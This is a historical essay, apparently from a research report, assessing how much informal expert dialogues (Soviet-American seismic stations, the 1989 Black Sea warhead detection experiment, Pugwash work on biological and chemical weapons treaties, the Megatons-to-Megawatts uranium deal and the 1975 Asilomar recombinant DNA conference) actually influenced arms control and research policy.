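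By then, members of Congress had good reasons to vote for a halt to testing even if they had never heard of the seismometers. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test in October 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Calls for End to All Nuclear Testing* described an undeclared Soviet moratorium in 1991, and by the end of that year the Soviet Union had dissolved. The stations probably had some influence on the House vote of 1986, but much less on the law of 1992. Their larger effect may have been to keep a test ban under discussion. Paine worked on test-ban legislation for most of the intervening years, and the two governments ran their own joint verification experiments in 1988, which he saw as an attempt to take the initiative back from the private scientists.

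### A warhead at sea

By 1988 the two governments were negotiating the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which would cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviets wanted it to cover nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The Americans refused, arguing that inspectors couldn't tell these missiles from non-nuclear ones. On a flight from Nevada that year, Velikhov and Cochran agreed to test whether radiation detectors could tell them apart.

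A Soviet scientist had told Velikhov that his instrument could detect a warhead from a mile away. American and Soviet physicists had already shown in a joint study that this was impossible. The number of neutrons that reach a detector falls with the square of the distance, so a detector a mile away would receive less than one five-hundredth as many as one at 70 metres, even if the air absorbed none.

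Velikhov persuaded Gorbachev to lend the scientists a cruiser, the *Slava*, which carried one nuclear-armed cruise missile. On 5 July 1989, off Yalta, an American team held a detector against the launch tube and identified the uranium and plutonium inside. The Soviets flew past in a helicopter carrying a neutron sensor and detected the warhead from as far as 70 metres. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues reported that the helicopter system was designed to detect a single warhead at 100 to 150 metres.

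The conditions were favourable because the launcher stood above deck with no shielding. Velikhov conceded that a navy could shield its warheads but argued that this would cost billions of dollars. Cochran told Columbia University he had known that the method couldn't verify the removal of warheads from ships, and had seen the Soviet interest in the problem as an opportunity to do some experiments.

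The experiment didn't lead to any verified limit in START. The US government had opposed it, and Cochran complained at the time that officials feared the findings would weaken their negotiating position. In June 1990 the two governments agreed to deploy no more than 880 of the missiles each, but this was a political promise without verification. In the autumn of 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, Bush and Gorbachev each ordered nuclear cruise missiles off their ships. These were unilateral decisions, so neither depended on a way to detect the other side's warheads. The missiles would almost certainly have left the ships when they did even without the experiment.

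The seismic stations probably achieved more than the Black Sea experiment because Congress controls the money for nuclear tests, so Markey could use the stations to challenge the president's policy directly. Three members of the House also watched the Black Sea experiment, but only the president's negotiators could write a rule into START, and they didn't want one.

After the experiment, Velikhov took the Americans to see reactors in the Urals that had made plutonium for Soviet bombs. Von Hippel and colleagues say this visit started the two countries towards a 1994 agreement to stop making plutonium for weapons. That seems to give the visit too much credit, since the American reactors had already closed and the Soviet Union was beginning to close its own.

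### What Gorbachev owed the scientists

The largest claims about these scientists concern Gorbachev's decisions. Evangelista credits the international disarmament movement with the idea of the 1985 test moratorium, and especially with Gorbachev's willingness to extend it. The publisher of Evangelista's book acknowledges that many observers consider such activists' influence negligible.

In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok takes a position between these two. He counts Velikhov among Gorbachev's inner group of advisers and says that ideas from the Western freeze movement reached Soviet leaders through scientists. But he considers Gorbachev's plans for domestic reform more important. Gorbachev wanted to raise living standards, and endlessly trying to match American weapons stood in the way. The Politburo already favoured arms talks. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 then made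 the danger vivid, and meetings with Western leaders reduced Gorbachev's fear of the West. Even his plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 came from Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko.

According to a declassified American assessment at the Reagan Library, Soviet leaders extended the test moratorium because they thought the political benefits outweighed the military risks. Gorbachev drew attention to messages of support from Western groups when he announced the extension. This suggests that the peace movement may have mattered as an audience he hoped to win over, though it doesn't rule out that the movement influenced his decision. In that case, the seismologists helped by making the moratorium more believable.

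The scientists' advice on SDI shows how hard it is to trace a change in a leader's beliefs. Velikhov and his colleagues argued that the Soviet Union could defeat a missile shield with cheap countermeasures and did not need one of its own. In September 1985 Gorbachev called missile defence "sheer fantasy", and over the next two years the government phased out most of the Soviet programmes. Von Hippel thinks this reflected the influence of Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who led the study recommending countermeasures.

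But Zubok finds that SDI continued to worry Gorbachev throughout 1986. At the Reykjavik summit that October, Gorbachev would not agree to deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless Reagan gave up testing missile defences in space. Velikhov's report on SDI was still secret when Zubok wrote, but Zubok cites indirect signs that Velikhov's commission wavered. Soviet leaders had also authorised research on countermeasures in 1983, before Gorbachev took power.

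Gorbachev dropped the link between SDI and other agreements in early 1987, and that December he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating 2,611 land-based missiles. By then Congress had limited SDI to research, the physicist Andrei Sakharov was arguing publicly that the programme would collapse by itself, and a political adviser, Alexander Yakovlev, had urged Gorbachev to drop the link. Velikhov told Spencer that he had not been strong enough to counter officials who were sure the Americans would build SDI. When asked who influenced Gorbachev, he named the officials first and called Akhromeyev the driving force. This admission is useful because he claims several successes for the scientists elsewhere in the interview.

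### Bomb uranium for power stations

The origins of the uranium deal are much easier to trace. In October 1991 the NRDC and FAS held a workshop in Washington on dismantling nuclear weapons. The Soviet delegation included Viktor Mikhailov, a leader of the Soviet bomb programme who had sat silently through the 1986 Moscow workshop. Thomas Neff, an expert on uranium markets at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also attended. The New York Times' *From Warheads to Cheap Energy* (2014) dates Neff's conversation with Mikhailov to 19 October.

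According to MIT Technology Review's *A Farewell to Arms*, Neff thought the two sides were talking past each other. The experts discussed how to tag and track warheads, while the Soviets kept saying they had no money. During a break, he suggested that Mikhailov sell the uranium from the warheads to the United States as reactor fuel. Mikhailov asked how much he could sell. Neff guessed 500 tons, based on a rough idea of the American stockpile, and Mikhailov thought he could do it.

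Weapons uranium is about 90% uranium-235, the isotope that makes up about 5% of the uranium in power station fuel. Mixing one ton of weapons uranium with 29 tons of uranium containing 1.5% uranium-235 gives 30 tons at about 4.5%. Paine told Columbia University that this technique was already well known, and that Neff's contribution was to work out how to sell so much fuel without upsetting the market.

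Neff published the proposal in the *New York Times* on 24 October, but no one in the US government took it up. He then helped Mikhailov write a letter to the State Department, which had to reply because Mikhailov was a senior Russian official. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, with Velikhov beside him, raised the sale with Bush. The governments signed an agreement in 1993, and their commercial agents signed the contract in January 1994, according to the Arms Control Association. The deal nearly collapsed in 1998 because Russia was receiving only about two-thirds of the value of its fuel. Congress provided $325 million to save it. By the end of 2013 Russia had diluted all 500 tons and earned $17 billion.

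The uranium deal is easier to trace than a change in a leader's beliefs, which can have many causes, and the leader may not know which of them mattered. The deal consists of letters, contracts and shipments that other people can check. An early trade report, *Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium (HEU) and Pu from nuclear weapons*, traced the proposal to Neff before anyone knew whether the deal would work, so hindsight can't explain the attribution. NRC (2014), the American nuclear regulator, also calls the programme his brainchild. The figure of 500 tons is the kind of distinctive detail that researchers look for in process tracing, but the account of how Neff arrived at it comes from Neff himself. Neither Cochran nor Paine heard the conversation, and they disagree about whether Neff also gave a talk.

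The 20,000 warheads that the deal is usually said to have destroyed are probably a conversion from 500 tons of uranium, at 25 kilograms per warhead, rather than a count of warheads destroyed. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms as enough for one simple bomb. Bush and Gorbachev had announced large cuts in their arsenals shortly before the workshop, so Russia would have dismantled many of the warheads anyway, but it might have kept the uranium. The deal made the cuts harder to reverse and left less material to steal. It also paid Russian nuclear workers when their government could barely do so.

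Soviet economic collapse made the sale possible, because a solvent government would have had little reason to sell its bomb material. Someone else might have arranged a sale, since Russia was so short of money and the technique was so well known. But American officials ignored the idea at first, and Neff made at least 20 trips to the former Soviet Union to keep the deal going, so the deal probably would have come later or been smaller without him.

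The workshop deserves less credit than Neff does. His article was due to appear within days whether or not he attended, and Paine didn't find Neff's name on the old invitation lists. The workshop gave him a chance to speak to Mikhailov in person. A Soviet official he met in Washington that autumn also gave him a business card, which he used to get into the Russian Foreign Ministry the following April without an appointment. If these contacts raised the chance of the deal from 40% to 60%, the workshop's expected contribution would be a fifth of 500 tons, or 100 tons, enough for 4,000 bombs at 25 kilograms each.

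The organisers had wanted their workshops to produce a system for the two countries to verify the dismantling of each other's warheads. Russian officials were open to it, according to Paine, but the Bush administration was not. For about a year, the Department of Energy tried to keep scientists at its laboratories from attending the workshops, because the discussions were "ahead of official policy".

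## Biological and chemical weapons: treaties, state control and a secret programme

Pugwash scientists also worked for decades on germ weapons and poison gas, and treaties now ban both. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons and toxins, but it has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for poison gas and has inspectors based in The Hague. British Pugwash (2025) claims that the first treaty "resulted from close cooperation" between Pugwash, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the British scientist Solly Zuckerman, and that Pugwash workshops helped develop the framework for the second.

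Perry Robinson, a British chemist who had taken part in this work since the late 1960s, gives the fullest account of it in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (1998). He called his conclusions about the work's influence tentative, partly because Pugwash's rules still barred him from revealing who had said what.

### The Pugwash study group

Twenty-six people met in the village of Pugwash in August 1959 to discuss biological and chemical warfare. It was the first time since the Cold War began that scientific experts on these weapons from East and West had discussed them at an international conference. Mikhail Dubinin, a chemist long associated with Soviet chemical warfare work, told the others that about two milligrams of certain nerve agents on the skin could kill a person. Western governments still kept even the chemical identity of these agents secret, and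 the US Army did not publish its own estimates of the lethal dose for about another twenty years.

The participants thought inspection would be "incomparably more difficult" for these weapons than for atomic ones. They urged all countries to join the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and to end official secrecy in microbiology and related research.

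Some biologists, including Martin Kaplan of the WHO and Matthew Meselson of Harvard, became more hopeful about inspection at a 1963 conference in Dubrovnik. On the beach, they discussed the Western European Union, a defence alliance whose inspectors already visited laboratories in some member countries. They proposed trying the same method in a few Eastern, Western and non-aligned countries.

Pugwash set up a study group on biological warfare the next year, and it met seven times by 1969. The new Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which Pugwash members had helped to plan, took over the practical work and ran trial inspections in several parts of Europe. But by early 1971 the governments negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention were deciding to leave out any serious verification. The treaty therefore did not use the group's main technical idea, just as the 1963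 test ban had not used the black boxes.

The group has a better claim to the idea of banning biological weapons separately. In October 1965 it decided to leave chemical weapons aside, because armies were too attached to them for a quick agreement. Britain proposed a separate biological treaty in 1968, by which time its ministers had heard about SIPRI's trial inspections. But the biologist Joshua Lederberg had proposed a treaty on germ warfare in the *Washington Post* in 1966, so the British could have found the idea elsewhere. SIPRI publicly opposed the separation, fearing that a treaty on biological weapons alone would seem to condone chemical ones. People connected with Pugwash therefore supported both approaches, and some of them could have claimed credit for either outcome.

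### Nixon's renunciation

The treaty became much easier to negotiate on 25 November 1969, when President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. A six-month National Security Council review involving every relevant agency had found that the weapons offered no compelling military advantage. The U.S. State Department's documentary history attributes the decision to this debate inside the administration.

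Outside experts discussed the same question on 25 July at a one-day meeting in Massachusetts held by the Salk Institute and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Meselson and Doty chaired it, and the 29 participants included Michael Guhin, a member of Kissinger's staff. Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, reported to Kissinger that the group saw little need for biological weapons and was very interested in a proposal by James Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, for a unilateral ban on using, making, stockpiling or researching them. Four months after the meeting, Nixon did most of what Wiggins had proposed.

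That resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kissinger replied that the government's own study was already well under way. Much of Slater's letter was about tear gas, which American forces in Vietnam were using at a rate of about 100 tons a month by early 1970. The group worried that this would make it easier for armies to start using deadlier gases. This concern conflicted with military practice, and the administration kept using tear gas and planned to tell the Senate that the Geneva Protocol did not prohibit its use.

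The same scientists made both cases to the same official. They succeeded on a weapon that officials considered nearly useless and failed on one that the army was using. This suggests that the weapon's military value mattered more than the quality of the meeting or its access to the White House.

Meselson also had his own access to Kissinger. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls working for the US arms control agency in 1963 and visiting Fort Detrick, the army's centre for biological weapons research. An officer told him that the army made anthrax there because it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson saw this as a reason to stop, because the United States, unlike most countries, could afford nuclear weapons and had nothing to gain by pioneering a cheap way to kill whole populations.

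Meselson and Kissinger had become friends at Harvard, where they ate lunch in the same building and attended the same arms control seminar. After Nixon's election they ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

Perry Robinson gives Pugwash a part in this, writing that Kissinger first encountered serious thinking about biological arms control in May 1967, when Meselson introduced him to the subject while both were at Pugwash workshops in Czechoslovakia. Meselson himself recalls having a car at a Pugwash meeting with Kissinger and driving him around. The two men worked next door to each other at home, so Pugwash probably added little to their contact.

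Meselson telephoned Kissinger on the evening of Nixon's announcement and asked whether his paper had been useful. According to the White House record of the call, Kissinger said it had, because it showed people inside and outside the government working together. He added that they had acted quietly, which made it hard for opponents to organise. Kissinger may have been flattering a friend, but if he meant it, the paper was useful mainly as a sign of outside support for a decision officials already favoured.

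Nixon had other reasons to act. The National Security Archive emphasises that the Vietnam War had intensified public criticism of the weapons programme. It also notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* also considers the possibility that Nixon wanted to discourage other countries from acquiring a "poor man's atomic bomb". Meselson made the same argument, but presidential advisers could easily have thought of it without him.

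### The decision on toxins

Nixon's announcement did not settle what to do about toxins, poisons produced by living things. Meselson's influence on this decision is easier to trace. In January 1970 he sent Kissinger a paper arguing that toxins were worse weapons than nerve gas. Toxins do not pass easily through the skin, so enemy soldiers would need only gas masks, not the cumbersome suits needed against nerve gas. He also warned that a toxin programme would damage the president's credibility, and quoted a *Washington Post* editorial's line that Nixon could "scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism". Guhin summarised the paper for Kissinger on 9 February and included the quotation. Nixon renounced toxins later that month.

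Meselson told Statecraft that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of toxin weapons and the State Department wanted to give them up completely. Kissinger recommended a compromise that would have allowed toxins made by chemists. Nixon chose the complete ban, and Kissinger later told Meselson that the section on the president's credibility was the only part that mattered.

If that is right, a president overruled his closest adviser for a reason he found in an outsider's paper. But the State Department already supported the complete ban, and anyone in Washington could have read the editorial. Meselson's memory is also imperfect. He now recalls that the editorial contrasted botulism with nerve gas. He also recalls that Britain wanted to keep toxins out of the treaty, but in 1970 he wrote that Britain was willing to consider including them.

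The treaty covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which matches the position Meselson had recommended. This is the part of the text most clearly connected to an outside expert, but Meselson influenced it through letters to a friend in the White House, without a conference.

### Workshops beside the chemical negotiations

Pugwash started a new study group on chemical weapons in 1974. By 1992 it had held 25 meetings, with 312 participants from 38 countries. Many of the meetings took place in Geneva, where governments were negotiating the chemical weapons treaty, and by the end the official negotiators outnumbered the traditional participants. Ideas could pass easily from the workshops to the negotiators, but they could also pass the other way, so it is hard to tell who thought of something first.

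One traceable contribution is a method for inspecting civilian chemical plants, many of which could also make ingredients for weapons. Inspectors had to detect any such production without learning trade secrets. The group made trial visits in West Germany in 1977, the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979, Switzerland in 1982 and East Germany in 1987. Negotiators later encouraged governments to run their own trial inspections, and the group helped compare the results.

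Another is a study of thiodiglycol, a textile-industry solvent that Iraq was buying to make mustard gas. The group and SIPRI examined how much the world normally produced and consumed, to find out which checks would best reveal a diversion to weapons. Perry Robinson says the study had a "concrete influence" on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals. This is his most specific claim about the treaty's text, though he doesn't say which entry changed.

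Events outside the workshops better explain why governments agreed to a treaty. Perry Robinson dates serious multilateral negotiations to 1984, ten years after the workshops began. That same year, UN investigators first confirmed that chemical weapons had been used against Iran. In January 1989, after Iraq had killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas at Halabja, 149 states met in Paris and reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol.

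Soviet policy also changed in 1987, when Gorbachev's government accepted inspections on demand and showed foreign delegations some of its chemical weapons. Moscow had long treated intrusive inspections as a cover for spying. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the United States dropped its plan to keep a small stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined the treaty. Perry Robinson does not connect either government's change to the workshops.

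The workshops more plausibly made the treaty easier to finish and carry out. Perry Robinson thinks the chemical industry might have cooperated without them, but more slowly and with more friction. Meselson points out that the industry had its own reasons to help. Its reputation had suffered after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a 1962 book about pesticides, and companies liked the idea of being seen to oppose chemical weapons.

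Governments began negotiating inspections for the biological weapons treaty in 1995, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Meselson puts much of the blame on the American drug makers' association, which opposed factory visits and, as far as he knows, consulted no chief executives. When he later asked Roy Vagelos, the head of Merck, Vagelos said his company would have welcomed the visits. But Vagelos spoke for only one company, and the US government had other objections. Pugwash ran workshops with the biological weapons negotiators throughout the 1990s, so regular contact with diplomats was evidently not enough to secure an agreement.

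The biological treaty still has no inspectors. In 2025 President Trump proposed an AI-driven system to verify it, but The Trench's *On suicide, riot control and ‘other peaceful purposes’ under the BTWC* found little substance in the proposal. Pugwash (2025) has reconstituted its working group on these weapons, with treaty verification among the most prominent topics proposed.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

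The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty in April 1972 and then greatly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and other diseases. Founders Pledge describes the Soviet effort as the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet programme comes from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik, who left for Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who reached the United States in 1992. Defectors have reasons to exaggerate, since their new hosts value them for what they know, and Alibek also published a popular memoir. But there is other evidence that the programme existed. American and British experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Claims about how much agent was produced, or what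 Soviet leaders believed, rely much more on personal testimony.

Soviet scientists continued to attend international meetings throughout this period. In 1974 the organic chemist Oleg Reutov became the first Soviet member of the Pugwash study group's steering committee. There is no evidence that he knew about Biopreparat, and the Soviet government had no need to tell him. There is also no sign that Millionshchikov knew of the expansion when he listed the biological treaty among Pugwash's achievements in September 1972. When a government hides a programme from most of its own scientists, those it sends abroad can deny in good faith that the programme exists.

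Alibek claims that Soviet officials thought Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick and took the defensive research at Fort Detrick as proof that American weapons work was continuing. Founders Pledge suggests that more exchanges between experts could have shown that the research was defensive and might have prevented the expansion of the Soviet weapons programme.

This view has some merit. The Pugwash group on biological weapons had stopped meeting under its own name by 1970, its successor worked mainly on chemical weapons, and the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 left biological weapons off their agenda. Biologists from the two countries therefore had fewer chances to discuss the subject just as the Soviet programme was growing.

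But Alibek's claim is also a convenient excuse for the programme he helped to run. Even if Soviet officials were sincere, a tour of Fort Detrick could not have shown them that the Americans had no secret laboratory elsewhere. Meselson had predicted in his toxins paper that if Fort Detrick were more open, foreign advocates of germ weapons could no longer argue that the United States was making them. If Alibek is right, Soviet advocates made that argument anyway.

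This history complicates any credit that Pugwash deserves for the treaty. The United States did renounce biological weapons, but it did so before the treaty and independently of it. The treaty made the Soviet Union look respectable while it hid its own programme. The treaty did not prevent that programme from expanding, though it may have done little to cause the expansion, since the programme existed before 1972 and might have grown anyway.

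Soviet chemists also developed new nerve agents, later known as novichoks, while diplomats were negotiating the chemical treaty. The treaty bans all toxic chemicals intended as weapons, but its members did not agree to add novichoks to its lists until 2019. The treaty had inspectors and followed years of expert workshops, yet its original lists omitted a class of weapons that one of the main parties had kept secret.

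### How governments controlled their delegates

Communist governments sent people to Pugwash conferences to watch the scientists they had chosen and briefed. Vladimir Pavlichenko, an official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, attended each of the first fifteen conferences. According to Perry Robinson, people throughout Pugwash assumed that Pavlichenko was a KGB officer, and Pavlichenko must have known this but did nothing to correct it. Soviet scientists would have had to assume that Moscow would hear what they said in front of him.

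The Chinese government controlled its delegation to pursue state interests, contrary to the Pugwash rule that scientists attend as individuals. Evangelista and colleagues discuss this case and report that Communist Party control ruled out independent participation from Czechoslovakia. This matters for the study group because the Czechoslovak biologist Ivan Málek helped write its first inspection proposal, and three of its seven meetings took place in his country. Official approval may have helped the group's work, but it also means we can infer little from Málek's support for inspections about what a Czechoslovak scientist would have proposed freely.

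American officials tried to steer Pugwash too. They barred some government advisers from private contacts with Soviet scientists, and worried that propagandists were becoming too influential at the conferences. Walt Rostow, a White House adviser, wanted "serious discussions between technicians". Some American delegates stayed in close touch with the White House, partly because this made foreign scientists take them more seriously. Americans could still criticise their government's policy at a conference and expect to attend the next one, but such criticism was much riskier for Soviet or Chinese delegates.

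It is unclear how much this steering achieved. Kraft and colleagues note that Soviet attempts to influence Western debates about peace and arms control are well documented, but that their effect on policy is not.

### What delegates reported home

Close government control can make a meeting more influential. A delegate who has to report to the authorities will pass on foreign ideas that might otherwise never reach them, and even a KGB officer taking notes can carry ideas back. Organisers of today's AI talks also expect participants to brief their governments. Foreign contacts could also supply facts. Founders Pledge cites Evangelista's finding that the Soviet military kept even basic figures on the balance of forces so secret that moderates in Moscow had to get them from foreign colleagues.

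But a government can use the same channel to spread false reassurance, and honest delegates may be the most effective at spreading it. Suppose American analysts think there is a 40% chance that Moscow has a secret germ weapons programme, and Soviet biologists at a conference deny it. The biologists would certainly deny it if there were no programme, and would deny it 95% of the time if there were one, because most of them would not know about it and the rest could not admit it. Their denial should lower the analysts' estimate only from 40% to 39%. But suppose the analysts wrongly believe that their Soviet friends would usually have hinted at a real programme, and would have denied it only 30% of the time. They will then lower their estimate to 17%. Friendship makes people talk more openly at meetings, but it also makes this mistake more tempting.

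In 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The US government suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, who had done as much as anyone outside government to end the US biological weapons programme, considered the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1988 he helped to arrange for Soviet medical experts to present it to American scientists in three cities. The US government did not accept the explanation, which probably limited the harm, but the visit gave a false account a respectful scientific audience.

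Founders Pledge advises organisers to question participants soon after a dialogue, to guard against disinformation, and to compare what they heard with other evidence. Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and found the crucial evidence there: most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military laboratory.

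## Scientists setting rules for their own research: Asilomar, 1975

Scientists who opposed germ weapons or missile defence had to persuade governments to act. Molecular biologists who worried about their own experiments in the early 1970s could simply stop doing them, and in 1974 many of them did. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how the work could safely resume. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted their conclusions as interim rules the next day. Few informal expert meetings have had such a quick effect, and advocates of scientific self-regulation have cited this one ever since. (Organisers of a 2017 meeting on AI even chose the same site.)

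### Recombinant DNA and the feared accident

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually start with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at a particular sequence. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut in the same way. The researchers attach the foreign piece to a carrier, or vector, such as a virus or a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium). They then put the vector into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA as it multiplies.

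In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *Escherichia coli*, the human gut bacterium that most researchers used. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a young virologist, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg in June to object. If the bacteria escaped and settled in people's intestines, they might spread the genes of a tumour virus from person to person. According to the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Berg was outraged at first, but he consulted friends and colleagues and stopped the experiment.

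Some evidence already suggested that SV40 was harmless to people. Several million had received polio vaccine contaminated with it in the 1950s. In January 1973 Berg organised a first, smaller meeting at Asilomar, where virologists reviewed the records and found no sign of extra cancers. But those people had received the virus itself, and nobody knew what its genes would do inside a gut bacterium.

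### From a letter to a moratorium

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is the most detailed account of what followed. Fredrickson became director of the NIH soon after the 1975 meeting and had to defend the rules that came out of it, but he used the original tape recordings and interviewed participants.

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a regular scientific meeting in New Hampshire, that he and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The discussion lasted about half an hour on the last morning. The participants who had not yet left voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and to publish the letter.

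The Academy put Berg in charge. On 17 April 1974 he met six colleagues for a day at MIT, and in July their committee published its own letter. The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. It also asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

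Researchers seem to have obeyed this moratorium, although nobody was checking. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a memorandum pledging to stop experiments he was already doing, which is good evidence that the letter changed what people did in the laboratory. The field was small enough for its leaders to know almost everyone in it. Cohen's plasmid was the only one then known to be suitable, so anyone who wanted to do such an experiment had to ask for it.

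An earlier attempt at voluntary rules had gone less well. From 1972, the NIH asked outside scientists who wanted certain hybrid viruses to sign an agreement about precautions. Fredrickson reports that a number of them did not follow it.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

Berg chose the participants. About 90 were American and 60 came from 12 other countries, and nearly all were molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended after promising to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it on 24 February 1975 and warned the scientists that if they couldn't agree, there was nobody else to appeal to.

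The scientists spent most of the first three days on technical talks. Alexander Capron, a law professor invited by the organisers, stood near the only payphone and listened to scientists calling their laboratories. The callers were excited about new experiments and said almost nothing about limits.

When the scientists did discuss safety, they disagreed. A working group proposed detailed restrictions on experiments with plasmids. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which of its members had experience handling organisms that could cause one, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without such restrictions, because nobody could quantify the risks.

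Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, promoted what he called biological containment. If researchers used bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside a laboratory, an escape would do little harm. The idea wasn't completely new, but it turned a dispute about unknown risks into a problem that molecular biologists knew how to work on. One group stayed up late on the second night and by morning had designed a safer virus vector on paper. Cohen was less impressed, and compared waiting for safer vectors to waiting for the Messiah.

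On the third evening, the lawyers spoke. Capron told the scientists that deciding which risks were acceptable was an ethical judgement, and that freedom of thought did not include freedom to injure people. Roger Dworkin, another law professor, said that an accident could expose them and their universities to a multimillion-dollar lawsuit. He added that federal law required employers to keep workplaces free from hazards, not just reasonably free.

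Several participants remember this session as a shock. Fredrickson writes that it strengthened the scientists' resolve to show that they could finish what they had begun. Maxine Singer and her husband, a lawyer who had organised the panel, had privately asked Capron to shake people up. But Baltimore had announced on the first morning that the organisers would present a statement on the last, so the lawyers didn't prompt the statement. They probably made the organisers draft it more carefully and made the audience more willing to accept it.

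The organisers worked on the statement overnight. The next morning an overwhelming majority voted to end the pause and proceed with appropriate safeguards. The details were harder to settle, and people were still arguing when the lunch bell rang. Berg called for a vote on the whole document as a provisional statement, and only four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. The vote therefore shows that nearly everyone wanted an agreement, but it is much weaker evidence that they agreed on the rules.

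### Matching experiments to containment

The organisers published the result that June as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its main principle was that containment should match the estimated risk. It described four levels, from minimal to high. Minimal containment meant wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench, while high containment meant airlocks, showers and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria and vectors. Scientists were to put off some experiments, including any with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

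This principle helped people who disagreed about the danger accept the same rules. Pessimists got strict precautions at the start, and optimists got a promise to relax them if the evidence was reassuring.

Combining two kinds of barrier can also make an accident far less likely. Suppose bacteria escape from a laboratory in one experiment in 1,000, and the escaped bacteria have a one in 10,000 chance of surviving long enough to pass on their foreign DNA. If the two failures are independent, the DNA spreads in one experiment in ten million. In practice, a careless laboratory might both spill its cultures and use the wrong strain, so the risk would be higher.

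An NIH advisory committee spent more than a year turning the principle into detailed guidelines, which the NIH issued on 23 June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two kinds of containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, an isolated maximum-security laboratory. Biological containment for *E. coli* had three levels. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain, K-12. EK2 was a version weakened so that foreign DNA would hardly ever survive outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

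| Foreign DNA to be put into *E. coli* | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Mixed fragments of a plant's DNA | P2 and EK1 |
| Mixed fragments of a bird's DNA | P3 and EK2 |
| One bird fragment, 99% pure and free of harmful genes | P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1 |
| Animal virus DNA | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Animal virus DNA, already cloned and shown to be free of harmful genes | P3 and EK2 |
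| The gene for botulinum toxin | Not permitted |

The guidelines would have allowed the experiment that Berg gave up in 1971. They prohibited experiments with DNA from tumour viruses of moderate risk, but the National Cancer Institute classed SV40 as low risk. Because SV40 is an animal virus, Berg would have needed either P4 and EK2 or P3 and EK3. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, which left P4 and EK2. He would have had to use one of the few weakened systems that the NIH had certified, and find space in one of the country's few P4 laboratories. Once he had isolated a piece of the virus and shown that it contained no harmful genes, he could have moved to a P3 laboratory.

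The Asilomar statement had been somewhat more lenient about this experiment. It recommended a weakened host and vector but only a moderate-risk laboratory, which roughly corresponds to P3. The NIH committee therefore tightened what the scientists had agreed rather than just copying it.

### Rules backed by grants

The guidelines were not law, but a researcher who ignored them could lose funding. Applicants for NIH grants had to estimate the hazards of their experiments and describe their precautions, and their institutions had to set up committees to certify the facilities. At first the rules bound only NIH-supported research (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies then agreed to require them. Singer expected private companies to comply voluntarily.

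Asilomar's route from meeting to outcome was unusually short and well documented. The NIH committee met for the first time on 28 February 1975, the day after Asilomar ended, and adopted the provisional statement for federally supported laboratories. The scientists did not have to persuade a minister or wait for a treaty, because the agency that received their advice already funded the research and relied on scientists like them to judge it.

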